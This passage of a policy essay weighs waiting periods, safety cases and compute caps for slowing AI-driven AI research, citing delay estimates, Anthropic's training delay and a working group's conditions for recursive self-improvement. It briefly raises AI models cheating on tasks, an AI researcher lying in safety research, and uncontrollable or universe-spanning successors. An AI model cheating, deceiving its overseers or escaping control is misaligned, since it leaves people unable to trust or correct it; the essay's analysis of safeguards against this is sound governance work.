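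There are two estimates of how much smaller. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes a model of how quickly automated research could advance. Gould and Bostock (2026) used that model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
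|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 months or more | 126 days |

The first two columns come from Lifland. He gives one median of about two months for the whole range of 60 to 90 days in the first column and 3.5 to 5 months in the second. He generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Both analyses depend on the same model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the numbers are. Still, Gould and Bostock give a convincing reason for the small effect, which is that the newest model a company may use is only slightly worse than the one it has to leave idle.

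In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals wouldn't provide it. An extra 126 days would also be too short for the two-year experiment. But it would be useful if researchers used the time well, and an agency that could lengthen the wait might gain much more time.

Anthropic has also moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. The company says no safety incident prompted this and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. According to The Straits Times, the delay allowed it to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months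 apart. Lifland's model estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate, but the security fixes may still turn out to be worth more than the delay.

### Too little or too much?

Many critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks they need many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so they probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would continue the research as slowly as possible without losing. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon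 of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Mowshowitz asks why Amodei is confident that people can build AI safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out. This is a serious gap, since a promise to stop is useful only if somebody can tell when to stop.

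Other critics don't trust a company to measure its own delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original date for pre-training and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Even an honest company can find that hard to decide, because stopping a model from cheating on its tasks makes it safer but may also make it better at them. The blog accepts that some delay probably took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Inspectors with access to the computer logs could check the 14-day rule fairly easily, but they would find it harder to judge what each experiment was for.

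Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks the proposal goes too far. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his objection that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects that rules only rich companies can follow will protect those companies from competition. These are fair warnings about a licensing agency. They apply less to a fixed waiting period, which gives officials little to decide, though Amodei wants an agency to be able to lengthen that period.

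*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) questions whether there is an urgent deadline. It argues that AI will transform society over decades, and that slow adoption will give people time to correct their mistakes and keep control without drastic measures. It recommends that governments reduce their uncertainty and make society more resilient, because severe restrictions would do more harm than good if AI turned out to be a normal technology. But the argument about slow adoption is weakest for AI research, because a company can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. A waiting period before that use would also cost much less than a ban, since the company could sell the model to its customers in the meantime.

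### Permission to continue

A waiting period ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has learned enough. The alternative is to let a project continue only when its developers have made a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under this rule, nobody may build B until its developers have made that case, however long it takes.

Under Amodei's principles, companies would assess the risks each time they begin training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and governments could block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. OpenAI's pause in September was similar, except that the company made the judgment itself.

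Westover and Sheffield's warning about a "stamp of approval" applies here because regulators can't yet reliably tell which models are dangerous. Their colleague Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research, which an inspector can measure without judging whether a model is safe. He accepts that a government should be able to block dangerous models, but only because that is better than trusting the companies.

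If the methods for judging safety are poor, a regulator should in principle reject every safety case, and the condition would then work like a pause. In practice, the regulator would face a company with a billion-dollar project, a plausible report and a rival close behind. If the law doesn't say what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator will probably approve some projects that it should have stopped. A compute cap doesn't have this weakness, but it also restricts harmless research and needs tightening as algorithms improve. Governments could use both, so that the cap slows everyone down while researchers learn how to judge a safety case.

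### Conditions that nobody could agree on

In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The group tried to specify when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and its leader wanted a list of specific and achievable conditions. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions, assuming that several would probably have to hold at once.

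The group's simplest conditions were about making the outside world more resilient, such as by repairing weaknesses in computer security first. The most demanding was a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. A condition in between, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was making sure that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

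He believes the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. Some imagined a much better version of today's AI, which would hack systems and prove theorems more easily but would act on the physical world only through existing connections. For them, better computer security was an obvious condition. Others imagined AI that ran factories and built robots while still thinking in ways that people could follow. In the most extreme outcome, the AI would understand the world so differently that people couldn't tell what it was doing.

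The amount of work needed before the deadline depends on which of these is likely. If the successor will be a better hacker and little else, a few years of repairs might be enough. If nobody will be able to understand it, repairs will hardly matter, and people need a reliable way to give it good goals before they lose the ability to follow what it does. Conitzer's condition is that people first learn to think clearly about which outcome to expect, and he isn't sure that anyone has given the question much thought. Answering it is a good example of early work in Ord's sense, because a clear answer would change what thousands of researchers do next and would cost very little compared with a training run.

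### What comes first

Sorting the work by its deadline gives a rough order.

| Work | When people need it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Secure weights, monitored chips and a reliable way to stop a run | Before the deadline | People need these to keep the first capable builder from building an uncontrollable successor |
| Ways to tell whether an AI researcher is honest | Before people rely on its safety research | Its mistakes or lies could affect everything that follows |
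| Experiments that take years | Before the deadline, with an early start | More AI labour may not shorten them |
| Legal powers and ways to verify an agreement | Before the deadline | Governments take years to set these up |
| A full method for aligning superintelligent AI | Before anyone builds a successor that nobody can control | People can wait for this only if they can reliably prevent that successor |
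| Sharing the wealth that stronger AI creates | Mostly afterwards | People can revise their decisions if they still have control |
| The size of review teams and the length of waiting periods | Depends on the speed of progress | A check that takes a month is easy with yearly successors and impossible with weekly ones |

The fifth row contains the main disagreement. People who think companies and governments can hold back for many years can postpone much of alignment research until they have better models to study. Those who think restraint will fail within a year or two have to do it immediately, with whatever they have. The second group should also worry more about tasks with many steps, because they have no time to repeat a step that goes wrong.

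In seventeen of Field's interviews, people worried that AI would advance faster than institutions could understand it and respond. Although the interviewees disagreed about red lines, they all wanted governments and the public to see more of what companies are doing, and governments to get better at forecasting AI and building safeguards. Field recommends that the government run its own test of how long a task AI can complete, question researchers at the leading companies regularly, and pay for research on verifying treaties. These measures would be useful on almost any timetable, and a government that waits until it is sure it needs them will probably get them too late.

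Field also argues that if recursive self-improvement never gets out of control, little will have been lost by preparing for it. That is true of his own recommendations, and probably of better security, which companies need anyway to keep out ordinary thieves. It isn't true of a pause that lasts for years and delays medical treatments. The work that sacrifices little can therefore start while people still disagree about the deadline, but most of them will need stronger evidence that it is near before they accept measures like a long pause.
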